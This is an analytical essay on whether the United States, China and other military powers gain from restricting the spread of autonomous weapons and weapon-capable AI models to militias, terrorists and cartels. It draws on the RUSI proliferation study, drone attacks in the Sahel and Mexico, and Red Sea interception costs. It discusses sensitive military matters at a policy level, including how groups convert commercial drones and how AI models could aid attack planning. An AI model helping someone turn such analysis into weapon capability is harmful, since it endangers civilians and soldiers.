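# Whether Military Powers Have a Self-Interest in Keeping AI Weapons from Non-State Actors

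## The claim and the terms it depends on

Armed forces are building weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and attack targets on their own, and AI companies are building general-purpose models that can help with almost any technical work, including work that can hurt people. Most public argument about military AI is about what states should do with it, including whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill and who is responsible for its mistakes. A narrower argument is about who else will get the technology. Some AI researchers and strategists hold that the strongest military powers should keep AI weapons away from terrorists, militias and criminals out of self-interest, because a cheap and capable weapon helps a weak actor more than a strong one. If they are right, the United States and China have a reason to restrict these weapons even if neither cares about the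 ethics of using them.

The claim grew out of the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. AI and robotics researchers released the letter on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. An early count by the institute gave 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other signatories, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that if any major power pushes ahead with AI weapons, an arms race is nearly certain. They expected every significant military power to mass-produce autonomous weapons, which, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly or rare raw materials, and predicted that these weapons "will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It would then be only a matter of time before the weapons reached the black market, and then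 terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

That is a forecast about how the weapons will spread, and the signatories used it to draw a conclusion about humanity. They did not argue that the military powers would be worse off. A defence minister could accept the whole forecast and still expect their own country to gain overall.

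Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT who co-founded the institute, added the missing step in the argument six years later. Interviewed for TNW's *'Slaughterbots' are a step away from your neighborhood* (2021) as a UN conference on these weapons opened in Geneva, he predicted that the biggest losers would be "countries that are militarily dominant, because these weapons are incredibly cheap". He said that legalising the weapons was clearly not in those countries' national security interest. He had already written in *Why Banning Killer AI Is Easier Said Than Done*, an excerpt from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, that he expected mass-produced killer drones to cost little more than a smartphone.

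Tegmark did not explain why cheap AI weapons would hurt strong militaries in particular. Presumably, his reasoning is that a dominant military owes its lead to things others cannot afford, such as satellites, aircraft carriers and years of training. It can already strike almost anyone, so a cheap drone that picks its own targets adds little to its reach, while the same drone gives a cartel or a militia a capability it never had. An actor's *adoption advantage* is what it gains from a new weapon over the means it already has. Tegmark's claim depends on this advantage being larger for the weak.

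Many defence analysts would disagree. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the decisive advantage lies in the software that coordinates thousands of drones at once. Few militias could build such software, and the paper compares the lead it would give a country to the lead that came with the first nuclear weapon.

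Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the 2015 letter, made the claim most fully in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022). He argued that anyone able to assemble very large numbers of autonomous weapons has a weapon of mass destruction, so states should agree on measures to stop non-state actors from building such arsenals out of civilian drones. Because those measures would be pointless if the same actors could buy autonomous weapons from an arms manufacturer, he concluded that the major powers "have every reason to support, rather than block, a treaty" banning lethal autonomous weapons altogether.

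Russell and the 2015 signatories describe different ways AI weapons could reach non-state actors. In the letter, weapons leak from state arsenals, which suggests that powers could prevent the problem by never building them. Russell worries about leakage too, but he starts with home-made weapons. A ban on military programmes would do little to stop these, because anyone with civilian drones and open-source software might build them.

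### Terms and hard cases

Here, "AI weapon" means either an *autonomous weapon*, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, or a *weapon-capable model*, an AI model whose abilities would materially help someone carry out a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The letter and Tegmark's 2021 remark concern only autonomous weapons. The wider term makes sense because in both cases a capability that once took a state's resources becomes available to a small group.

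A *military power* is a state with advanced armed forces and its own advanced military AI, chiefly the United States and China, then Russia and several others. A *non-state actor* is an armed group, terrorist organisation, criminal network or individual not acting as an organ of a state. *Proliferation* is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to actors who lacked it.

Writers on proliferation often conflate two policy responses to it. *Nonproliferation* means stopping or slowing the spread of a weapon, and it need not limit those who already hold it. *Self-restraint* means limits that a power accepts on its own development, possession or use, as the United States did when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. The last step of Russell's argument moves from nonproliferation to self-restraint. To stop a manufacturer from selling to militias, a state must control sales, but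 banning its own army's weapons goes further and needs a separate argument.

The definitions are harder to apply to borderline cases, such as a drone that a pilot flies by video link but that steers itself through the final dive once the pilot has marked a target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the US military's main policy on the subject. It classifies a weapon that only homes in on targets an operator has selected as semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts "fire and forget" missiles in the same class. The drone is also semi-autonomous by this standard, so it is not an AI weapon.

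The answer changes if the drone's software can also pick a truck out of a convoy by itself when the radio link drops. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes weapons that can operate fully autonomously but that militaries field as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A militia that captures one of these weapons gets the software but is not bound by the doctrine or policy. A weapon's capabilities therefore matter more to the question of spread than its first owner's intended use.

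Governments have recently settled on a test of the same kind. On 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss these systems, agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. In a United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group explains that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the group considered but did not adopt wording about its purpose or primary function. The chair also said that a weapon falls outside the characterisation if it can engage only a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, but inside it if they give the weapon a category and it chooses among the targets that fit it.

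The distinction between remotely piloted and autonomous weapons reflects a difference in labour. Russell points out that a small terrorist group can deploy only a few remotely piloted weapons, because each needs a pilot, but could deploy a very large number of autonomous ones. CSIS puts the crew for one first-person-view drone strike in Ukraine at three to six people. Piloted drones are already dangerous, but what armed groups have done with them is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because manpower still limits piloted attacks.

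A militia that a government arms and pays is still a non-state actor unless it acts as an organ of that government, as it would if absorbed into the army. Such a militia is a *proxy*, a non-state armed group that a state arms or directs for its own ends. Proxies should count as non-state actors even though including them makes the claim harder to defend, since a power that gives AI weapons to a friendly militia is proliferating on purpose, presumably because it sees some advantage in doing so. Sharing knowledge also counts as proliferation, because training can spread the means to make a weapon even when no weapon is transferred. Russell cites a *Washington Post* report that Iran's Quds Force trained militants to modify commercial drones for military use.

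Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the UN talks were designed for general-purpose models that can find flaws in software, since the directive excludes cyber capabilities and the talks concern conventional weapons. Yet a model can have offensive uses that nobody designed into it. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that could help with bioweapons but emerges solely from legitimate medical research. Software flaws are a harder case still, because defenders also need to find them to repair them. The ability to find flaws cannot be enough to make a model a weapon, or every good programming assistant would be one. A model counts as a weapon once it would materially help someone carry out an attack, which is a matter of degree, and the threshold will move as models and defences improve. A policy could not sensibly aim to keep such models from everyone,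 so it would have to govern who can use them, for what, and whether anyone can download them.

### What "self-interest" means

Self-interest here means a state's own security and power, apart from any moral duties it has. Security is the safety of its people, territory and forces. Power is its ability to get its way against others. A state can lose power without losing security. For example, if cheap weapons let a militia close a region to a great power's forces, that state is weaker even though nobody has attacked it at home.

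The definition of self-interest excludes many of the harms people fear from AI weapons. The 2015 signatories feared that warlords would use them for ethnic cleansing and that dictators would use them to tighten control of their populations. Tegmark told TNW that drug cartels would use the weapons to kill judges. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that non-state armed groups may acquire and misuse weapons of this kind designed to target people, and that criminals or terrorists may use them. These are serious reasons to act, but a massacre in a country where a great power has no stake does not make that power less safe, so a strictly self-interested government would give it no weight. Only harms to the powers themselves, their forces, or the allies and trade they depend on can support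 the claim.

An interest in an outcome is also different from an interest in paying for it. Every government would prefer a world in which terrorists lack AI weapons. That preference costs nothing and tells us very little about policy. Let H be the harm a power expects if the weapons spread unchecked, d the share of that harm that its own restrictions would avert, and C what the restrictions would cost it. The power has an interest in the outcome whenever H is above zero. It has an interest in paying only when

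d × H > C.

The difference can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the harm is 100, a power gives up 20 by restricting supply, and restricting alone would avert only 5 per cent of the harm because buyers would turn to other suppliers. The power would give up 20 to avert 5, so it should decline, however much it fears the outcome. If its rivals also restrict supply and its own participation now averts 40 per cent, it gives up 20 to avert 40, so it should take part, even though the harm at stake is still 100.

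### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Without restriction, non-state actors will get AI weapons that matter.
2. This would seriously harm the military powers.
3. Restriction can prevent it, or delay it by a useful amount.
4. The benefit to the powers exceeds the cost, including the exports, proxies and weapons they would have to forgo.
5. Rival powers can restrict together well enough.

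Military powers have a self-interest in restricting the spread of AI weapons to non-state actors and in bearing the cost of doing so.

The conclusion depends on every one of these premises. If the first is false, there is nothing to prevent, and if the second is false, the harm falls on someone other than the military powers. Evidence that militias can get a weapon is easily mistaken for evidence that great powers should fear it. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the London defence institute RUSI, treats the two questions separately. It concludes that non-state actors can already get the parts and skills for a minimal home-made autonomous weapon, but that such weapons are often fragile and individually make no decisive difference to a modern military. At scale they could still cause trouble, particularly for Western forces that lack numbers. So "weapons that matter"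 in the first premise has to mean weapons good enough, or numerous enough, to do the harm in the second.

Evan Ackerman disputed the third premise in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as soon as the 2015 letter appeared. He argued, as Gizmodo reported that week, that nobody would be able to stop autonomous armed robots from existing, and that the effort should go into making them behave ethically. Russell concedes much of this. He sees no practical way to stop the code from spreading once someone has adapted it to kill, and no obvious way to stop people from making small numbers of weapons at home. But he thinks that by controlling the physical drones, states can still prevent anyone from accumulating weapons in large numbers. That premise is much more modest than "restriction works", and it is enough for the argument only if most of the harm comes from large numbers of weapons.

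Supporters of a ban tend to assert the fourth premise more than they argue for it. *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones, 2021), written for the Future of Life Institute, states that the risks significantly outweigh the benefits "even for the world's most advanced military programs". That may be true, but how much a military power would lose varies greatly between policies. Refusing to sell armed drones to unreliable customers would mean losing some revenue and influence, whereas a power that gave up its own autonomous weapons while a rival kept theirs could lose a war.

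Fifth, how much cooperation is "well enough" depends on the weapon. If one country controls an essential component, it may achieve a lot alone. If many countries can supply a working substitute, a single holdout undoes the restraint of all the others, a weakest-link problem.

The low cost of AI weapons also supports some of the premises while weakening others. It makes the first two plausible, since the weapons spread because they need no rare materials, and they hurt the dominant powers because weak actors can afford them. But it is also the main reason to doubt the third and fifth, since weapons that are easy to make are hard to withhold and have many possible suppliers. The argument works best for weapons that a well-funded armed group can afford but that depend on some part, model or skill states can still control. Whether many AI weapons meet both conditions is an empirical question,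 and the answer may well differ between drone swarms and weapon-capable models.

Even if all five premises hold, the powers may not act on the interest. Governments misjudge their interests, and the ministry that would lose a weapons programme is rarely the one that would get credit for preventing an attack. When Tegmark made his remark in 2021, the United States was rejecting binding rules in favour of a voluntary code, and China and Russia had shown little enthusiasm for a treaty. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the US government still did not support a ban. Opposition to a ban is poor evidence about whether nonproliferation serves these governments' interests, even if they are best placed to judge, because a government that refuses to give up its own autonomous weapons may still want very much to keep them from everyone else. Tegmark did not expect self-interest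 alone to persuade the powers. He hoped that autonomous weapons would eventually become so stigmatised that every military power would come under pressure to agree to a ban.

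## Whether non-state actors can obtain and use AI weapons

Armed groups from Mexico to Myanmar now attack with drones, and in nearly all documented cases a person flies the drone. This record doesn't settle whether the first premise is true, that non-state actors will get AI weapons that matter unless someone restricts them. Groups that have already learned to buy, arm and fly small aircraft may adopt autonomous ones next. Or piloted drones may serve them well enough, and a militia may lack the money, industry and organisation to get autonomous weapons in useful numbers.

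### The RUSI study

A 2024 RUSI study by Paul O'Neill, Sam Cranny-Evans and Sarah Ashbridge is the most direct attempt to judge how far autonomous weapons will spread. It examines what that spread would mean for Western armed forces. They reviewed policy documents, industry research and legal texts between August 2022 and April 2023, searched blogs and YouTube to see what lone hobbyists were building, and interviewed three experts. Their ratings are judgements rather than calculated probabilities, and predate the recent wave of drone attacks in West Africa.

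Their definition of an autonomous weapon does not require AI, so it includes Israel's Harpy, which loiters in the air and attacks radars that match its catalogue. They sort the weapons into three classes because the definition could cover both a converted hobby drone and a stealthy uncrewed jet.

| Class | What it covers | Likelihood of spread | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | Home-made weapons using commercial parts and public software | Very high, especially to non-state actors | Low in small numbers, more serious at scale |
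| Military off the shelf | Factory-made weapons on the arms market | High, though slightly lower than for home-made weapons | Higher than for home-made weapons, especially at scale |
| Boutique | Very expensive systems for specific tasks, such as breaking through an enemy's air defences | Low beyond the wealthiest states | Very high |

Someone could still use a home-made weapon to kill a political leader or commit an isolated atrocity, but the impact ratings concern the effect on modern armies. Boutique systems get the opposite ratings because they cost billions of dollars to develop and the governments that own them want to keep the technology to themselves.

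According to RUSI, an autonomous weapon must offer an adoption advantage to spread. It has to do a job at least as well as people or existing weapons do, cost less, and be easy enough to develop and deploy that the effort does not cancel the gain. This is harder to achieve in rich militaries, where a swarm of drones may be deadlier than one drone but no better than an artillery barrage the army can already fire. In Ukraine, Russian gunners have hit targets within five minutes of a drone spotting them, and most of that time goes on loading, aiming and the flight of the shell, so automating the process would save little. A weaker force without such artillery has more to gain, particularly if it is fighting for survival.

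This supports Tegmark's intuition that cheap AI weapons do more for the weak. But it is only partly relevant, because the weak now have piloted drones. In 2026, an armed group may gain little from a drone that finds its own target over one that a member steers. The gain becomes large if the enemy can jam the radio link between pilot and drone, or if the group has more drones than people who can fly them. One can check whether either condition holds by looking at what armed groups have done.

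### How the weapons could reach armed groups

People who build their own weapons don't need a supplier that a government would recognise as an arms dealer. Basic image recognition takes little expertise, according to RUSI, which gives the example of pet owners who built cat flaps that stay locked when the cat is carrying prey. One of them learned to program in order to do it. Recognising military vehicles can be nearly as simple if an army uses the same few types over the same terrain for years, as NATO forces did in Afghanistan. Outside such narrow settings, O'Neill and his colleagues doubt that armed groups or small states could collect enough training data to cover everything a weapon might meet, and smoke or camouflage can defeat its camera. They also think a group would struggle to buy and convert very large numbers of drones without leaving a trail, which partly supports Russell's hope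 of preventing large arsenals by controlling the physical drones.

Factory-made autonomous weapons are also on the market, though the clear examples of sales are to governments. The Chinese company Ziyan reportedly sold the United Arab Emirates a drone that can search for targets and choose when to fire, although it is unclear how much a human operator controls. Azerbaijan, China, India, South Korea and Turkey have the Harpy, another autonomous weapon. RUSI says off-the-shelf weapons are spreading to anyone with enough money, including non-state actors, but the particular militias in its study got their advanced weapons from a state sponsor. Direct purchase by non-state actors seems plausible, but there is little evidence of it so far.

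*Diversion* is the passage of weapons from a lawful holder to an unauthorised one by theft, capture, corruption or resale. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, documented it in a 2017 report on Islamic State's weapons. Arms that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought in Eastern Europe, apparently for Syrian rebels, ended up with Islamic State, in one case within two months of leaving the factory. Although these were conventional arms, their diversion shows how quickly a supplier can lose control of any weapon it sends into a civil war.

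Captured equipment can be hard to use. In April 2026, rebels in the Malian city of Kidal temporarily seized an intact ground control station for the Bayraktar TB2, a large Turkish armed drone, according to *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, a study for a Moroccan think tank (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026). A control station is of little use without the aircraft, spare parts and a trained crew. A small munition that finds its own targets would be much easier to use after capture, since the software would replace most of the crew's skill. Many manufacturers require a human to approve each attack, but RUSI warns that someone with the right skills might override that step, or copy the weapon without it.

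State supply has probably mattered most so far. Iran has armed and trained the Houthis in Yemen, and RUSI calls it arguably the greatest proliferation risk of all the exporters it examined. Finabel (2026) cites research attributing the large majority of drone incidents worldwide since 2018 to Iran-aligned groups such as the Houthis and Hezbollah. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 90 per cent of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa, which is consistent with the importance of state supply. If hobby parts and online videos were enough on their own, attacks would probably be spread more evenly.

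States can supply skills as well as hardware. In the Reuters investigation *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, said Ukrainians trained its fighters during a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. The FLA was fighting Mali's army and the Russian forces that support it. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that Ukraine supports illegal armed groups in the region, and the reporters could not establish who provided the training.

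Groups also copy what they see in other wars. An analyst in Africa Defense Forum's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026) says Africa's extremists have innovated with drones largely on their own and can go to YouTube or Instagram to learn what is happening in Ukraine. Islamic State has been more deliberate, sending 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its West African affiliates, according to United Nations experts cited by Corey-Boulet and colleagues. After an Islamic State attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, in January 2026, Serwat, an analyst at the conflict monitor ACLED, noticed that militants in the group's video spoke a language more common around Lake Chad, which he thought might mean that experienced drone operators from another affiliate had come to help.

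The same thing seems to be happening in Latin America. *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes Mexican cartels adapting lessons from the Ukraine war. But autonomy is harder to copy than piloting skills and tactics. A fighter can learn a manoeuvre from a video, but copying recognition software requires the code or a captured drone. The war is producing plenty of both. One Ukrainian company, Saker, built software that identifies Russian armoured vehicles, and GNET describes a Russian first-person-view drone that can guide itself through the last part of its flight. RUSI expects the war to speed up proliferation as people capture such systems and share them with others who will reproduce them.

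### What armed groups have done

In 2016, Islamic State fighters in the Iraqi city of Mosul used drones to coordinate mortar fire and vehicle bombs against Iraqi troops. RUSI reports that in December they reputedly attacked with 70 armed drones almost simultaneously, which halted Iraqi operations. The drones were remotely piloted, so if the figure is right, the group carried out a mass attack without autonomous weapons. It had thousands of fighters and controlled a city at the time.

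In January 2018, drones built from plywood and plastic bags took part in a large attack on Russia's Khmeimim air base in Syria, which Russia said it had foiled, according to European Security & Defence (2025). These drones and the Houthis' much better long-range ones are hard to classify as either piloted or autonomous, because a drone that flies to coordinates someone entered before launch has no pilot during the attack but doesn't choose its target either. Such a drone is closer to a slow cruise missile than to the weapons described in the 2015 open letter.

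*On the Horizon*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that violent extremist groups other than the Houthis were still broadly following the pattern of drone use that Islamic State and al-Qaeda set between 2015 and 2017. According to Lawfare, groups in Africa began using drones for surveillance and propaganda around 2020 and only later for attacks.

The best-documented recent case is the Sahel, the dry belt of land south of the Sahara. In the first recorded drone attack there, in September 2023, al-Qaeda's regional affiliate, Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), dropped two bombs on a rival militia, but neither exploded. By mid-November 2026, JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks, and JNIM, the FLA and the FLA's predecessors had together carried out 235, according to ACLED data that Corey-Boulet and colleagues obtained. The drones cost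 a few hundred dollars each. Experts told the reporters that the groups buy commercial models, smuggle them into the desert and refit them.

These attacks can do real military damage, especially when combined with other weapons. On 28 September 2026, fighters ambushed a Malian and Russian convoy near Niono, first with drones and then on the ground, killing at least four Russians (Noude, 2026, *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones*). JNIM claimed the attack.

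On 11 March 2026 the FLA carried out the most advanced drone attack by any armed group in the Sahel, sending about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport in northern Mali. Press reports called the attack a swarm, which in military usage often implies that the drones fly autonomously and communicate with each other. Lyammouri and Milnes use the word only to mean a large coordinated launch, and report that 18 pilots flew the drones, which made the attack labour-intensive. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, and satellite images from the next day showed no major damage.

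Some footage from Mali shows drones "locking on" to vehicles, and Lyammouri and Milnes describe FLA operators adjusting the lock after a first hit. The drones may have an automatic tracking function, though Lyammouri and Milnes treat the footage as evidence of a skilled operator. Even with automatic tracking, the drones would be at most semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's standard, because a person chose the target.

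The evidence from elsewhere is thinner but similar. Lyammouri and Milnes name Myanmar's opposition forces, Hezbollah and Hamas as the only armed groups outside the region to have launched coordinated drone attacks on the scale of Gao. Here too, a "swarm" is not necessarily autonomous. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 the next year and 233 the year after, then 260 in just the first six months of 2023. Ukrainian counterintelligence has reportedly investigated whether people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly first-person-view drones, but attacks had risen steeply before those reports, so Ukraine cannot be the whole explanation. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the transfer so far has been of human skill rather than AI knowledge.

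Criminals elsewhere in Latin America have also taken up drones. *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) describes a raid by some 2,500 police officers and soldiers during which a bomb aimed at them fell from the sky. The US task force that watches for cartel drones on the Mexican border warned in September 2026 that the operations "get more creative every day" (Vincent, 2026, *Cartel drone ops on the U.S.-Mexico border 'get more creative every day'*). So far, these operations have not required drones that choose their own targets.

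In none of these cases is there good evidence that a non-state actor's drone selected and attacked a target by itself. The best-known claim of an autonomous attack in a civil war comes from a 2021 UN report, which said that the Kargu, a Turkish drone, had hunted fleeing targets in Libya. RUSI notes that others dispute the details and that it is unclear how much autonomy the Kargu has. State-backed developers are further along. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone with NATO backing chose and bombed a target in September 2026, though it relied on a map that people had drawn. *It’s Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) also points to AI-guided drones in current wars. So armed groups cannot be lagging because the technology does not work at all.

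### Why groups have not needed autonomy, and what could change

Armed groups in the Sahel have had little reason to replace their drone pilots with AI, because their opponents rarely use counter-drone equipment. Lyammouri and Milnes examined 245 drone incidents between September 2023 and July 2026 and found that defenders used such equipment in only ten. A drone that can fly without a radio link offers little advantage when the link nearly always works. In April 2026 the FLA attacked a position where Malian forces reportedly had jammers, but the jamming seems to have had no effect. Lyammouri and Milnes suspect that the operators controlled the drones through fibre-optic cable, which carries no radio signal to jam. Cable control gives a group one benefit of autonomy, resistance to jamming, without any new software.

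Saving labour is a better reason to adopt it. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate, from Ukrainian training data adjusted for conditions in the Sahel, that the attack at Gao took about 8,600 hours of training and a wider team of around 54 people. They think the FLA may have started preparing as early as July 2024, about 20 months before the attack. The FLA may have trained its pilots with less effort than Ukraine does. But even half the estimated effort would be a large commitment for a rebel group, so it would make sense to replace some of it with software if the software were good enough.

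Lyammouri and Milnes, however, think a shortage of drones, rather than of skill, is more likely what stops these groups from doing greater damage, since the groups have demonstrated every advanced tactic but use none of them in volume. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. To approach that number, a group would have to mobilise an industry or find a state sponsor. Autonomy could ease the shortage by reducing the number of drones used up in training. Lyammouri and Milnes calculate that the FLA used up about 180 drones in training to fly 25 in the attack. If software could replace most of that training, a group could use far more of its supply in attacks.

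Some scholars dispute the expectation that drones will spread easily. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two political scientists, argued in the journal *Security Studies* in 2016 that the low price of a drone is misleading, because drone warfare also requires an industry that can build suitable aircraft, organisations that can train people and use intelligence, and communications infrastructure and bases. An actor that buys only the aircraft gets little of the advantage that the United States got from its drones.

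Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argues more generally in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers have spread slowly because they require a lot of money and organisational change. But states do not always have the advantage under this theory. Horowitz also studied suicide terrorism, which costs little but requires a group to change how it fights, and found that younger groups with less settled habits adopted it more readily. A young militia could adopt autonomous drones faster than an old army for the same reason. RUSI also says that groups without military procedures innovate differently, though it adds that the results may be haphazard. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) likewise attributes terrorist groups' adoption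 of drones both to factors within the group and to what its surroundings make possible.

The sceptics are clearly right about advanced systems. No militia is about to operate a stealthy uncrewed jet, and one would be of little use without the rest of an air force. But they were too pessimistic about small home-made drones, or at least their argument does not apply to them. The Gillis had in mind a way of fighting that depends on long-range aircraft and satellite links, and armed groups have found a cheaper one. The FLA went from a training course to its first attack in about ten months. It later used aircraft that cost a few hundred dollars to strike the control infrastructure of Mali's expensive Turkish drones.

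Off-the-shelf weapons are the difficult class. Here the sceptics are right that industry and organisation matter, but a sponsor can provide both. The Houthis did not need Iran's factories on their own soil to benefit from them. So for these weapons the decisive question is whether some state will supply a group, more than whether the group could manage alone. JNIM and the FLA have no sponsor able to supply drones in bulk, and their record shows the difference. As of July 2026, Lyammouri and Milnes found, JNIM had shown no new capability in over a year and was mostly dropping bombs from reusable drones, which saves its stock. (Analysts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues in November that JNIM had increased its one-way attacks during 2026, so the plateau may be ending.)

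The first premise is strongest for small numbers of crude autonomous weapons, where the stakes are lowest. Without restrictions, some armed groups will very probably build or acquire a few of these weapons within the next several years, because the parts are available, the software is spreading, and defenders who buy jammers will give groups a reason to use it. It is much less certain that these groups can get enough of them to trouble a great power. The main obstacle is the supply of drones, which software alone cannot solve, and the best evidence that a group can overcome it comes from groups with state backing.

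### Weapon-capable models

Weapon-capable models spread differently because a user needs no drones or pilots. Someone who can download or misuse a model has most of what it offers. Kempkey and colleagues consider this while asking whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of great-power war deserve more attention as sources of catastrophic risk. For terrorism, they multiply the rate of attempts by the chance of success and the severity of the result, then judge how AI would change each factor.

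They think AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. A lone attacker can get advice that adapts to the situation, as a human accomplice's would, without the risk of involving another person. They are more confident in this than in some of their other claims because people have already used AI in documented plots. But they consider greater severity only a realistic possibility, because a good plan does not remove the practical difficulties of carrying it out. Their ratings cover the direction of each change, not its size, and all assume that such actors gain access to sufficiently capable models. The documented plots are evidence that non-state actors try to use models for violence, but they do not show that a model has yet turned an attack that would have failed into a catastrophe.

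Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, suggests where a model would help and where it might not. RUSI recounts that one member with a master's degree in chemistry developed the gas, and the attack killed 12 people and injured about 5,000. The gas became less pure when the cult tried to produce more, and its biological programme was less effective. A model could supply missing expertise and help diagnose what went wrong. But someone would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, so the Gillis' point about organisation applies in part to chemical and biological weapons. It applies much less to cyberattacks, because planning and execution both happen on a computer and a capable model can do much of the work itself.

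AI models could also weaken the barriers to autonomous drones. RUSI finished its literature review in April 2023, when writing recognition software still required a programmer. "You use AI to teach you how to use AI," Niccola Milnes told Africa Defense Forum about extremists who want to turn commercial drones into weapons. A group that already has the drones and lacks only a competent programmer is in a much better position than it was when RUSI made its assessment. A model cannot, however, provide a militia with a factory or with images of targets that nobody has collected.

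## What military powers would lose if these weapons spread

An armed group with AI weapons could harm a military power in four ways. It could erode the advantage that the power's expensive forces provide, make intervention abroad costlier, or attack the power's own territory. It could also start a crisis between two powers if one blames the other for the group's attack. No armed group has clearly used an autonomous weapon yet, so most of the evidence concerns piloted drones, drones that fly to preset coordinates, and missiles.

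### The cost of shooting down cheap drones

The best evidence that cheap weapons can wear down an expensive force comes from the Red Sea. The Houthis began attacking merchant ships there in October 2023, and the US Navy spent much of the next 15 months shooting down their drones and missiles. Axios' *The Pentagon's growing costly headache* (2024) quotes Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, complaining to senators about using a $3 million missile to stop a $50,000 drone.

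The usual way to express the problem is a cost-exchange ratio. If a drone costs *a*, an interceptor costs *i*, and the defender fires *n* interceptors at each drone, then for every dollar the attacker spends the defender spends

n × i ÷ a.

An SM-2, the Navy's standard air-defence missile, costs roughly $2 million, according to Axios. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* reports that the head of US naval surface forces said ships had fired 120 SM-2s in those 15 months and that the Navy averaged about two rounds per incoming missile. Firing two SM-2s at a $50,000 drone would cost 80 times as much as the drone. If the Navy had fired all 120 at such drones, it would have spent $240 million to destroy 60 of them, and the Houthis would have lost $3 million.

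The real ratio was probably lower. The Navy must have fired many of the SM-2s at cruise and ballistic missiles, which cost more than drones, and it often used guns, jamming and aircraft against the drones. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from the NATO-accredited centre JAPCC, cites a Forbes estimate that destroyers once spent $17 million to shoot down 24 Houthi missiles and drones, or about $700,000 each. The ratio would be 14 to 1 if every target had been a $50,000 drone. Attackers also pay for the drones that don't reach their targets. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends roughly $350,000 on Shahed-type drones for each target it hits in Ukraine.

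Cheaper interceptors change the result much more than these corrections do. In February 2024 the US Army bought 600 Coyotes, which are small anti-drone interceptors, for $75 million, or $125,000 each. Ukraine builds interceptor drones for about $1,000 each. Livingstone (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that the United States and its allies asked for Ukraine's help after using up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days. The comparison below keeps the $50,000 drone and the two shots, and leaves out radars, launchers and crews.

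| Interceptor | Price each | Cost of two shots | Defender's spending per dollar of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-2 missile | $2 million | $4 million | $80 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $250,000 | $5 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000 | $2,000 | $0.04 |

With the cheapest interceptor, the attacker spends 25 times as much as the defender. But a navy cannot simply swap one interceptor for another. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* points out that a short-range weapon protects only the ship that fires it, while a ship guarding merchant traffic has to cover a wide area. Attackers also adapt, as Russia has by sending jet-powered drones that are harder to catch. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, puts the cost of stopping one at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the interceptor.

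The ratio is also a poor guide to whether a shot was worth firing. CSIS and Peter Mitchell, a US Army air-defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, instead compare the interceptor's price with the value of what it protects. A destroyer costs about $2 billion, so a $2 million missile pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the ship by more than one in a thousand. The United States can afford many such shots. Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second-ranking officer, told senators in March 2025 that the fighting in the Red Sea and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had consumed $2.3 billion of munitions (Fabey, *US VCNO cites need to increase munitions production*). That is well under one per cent of annual US military spending.

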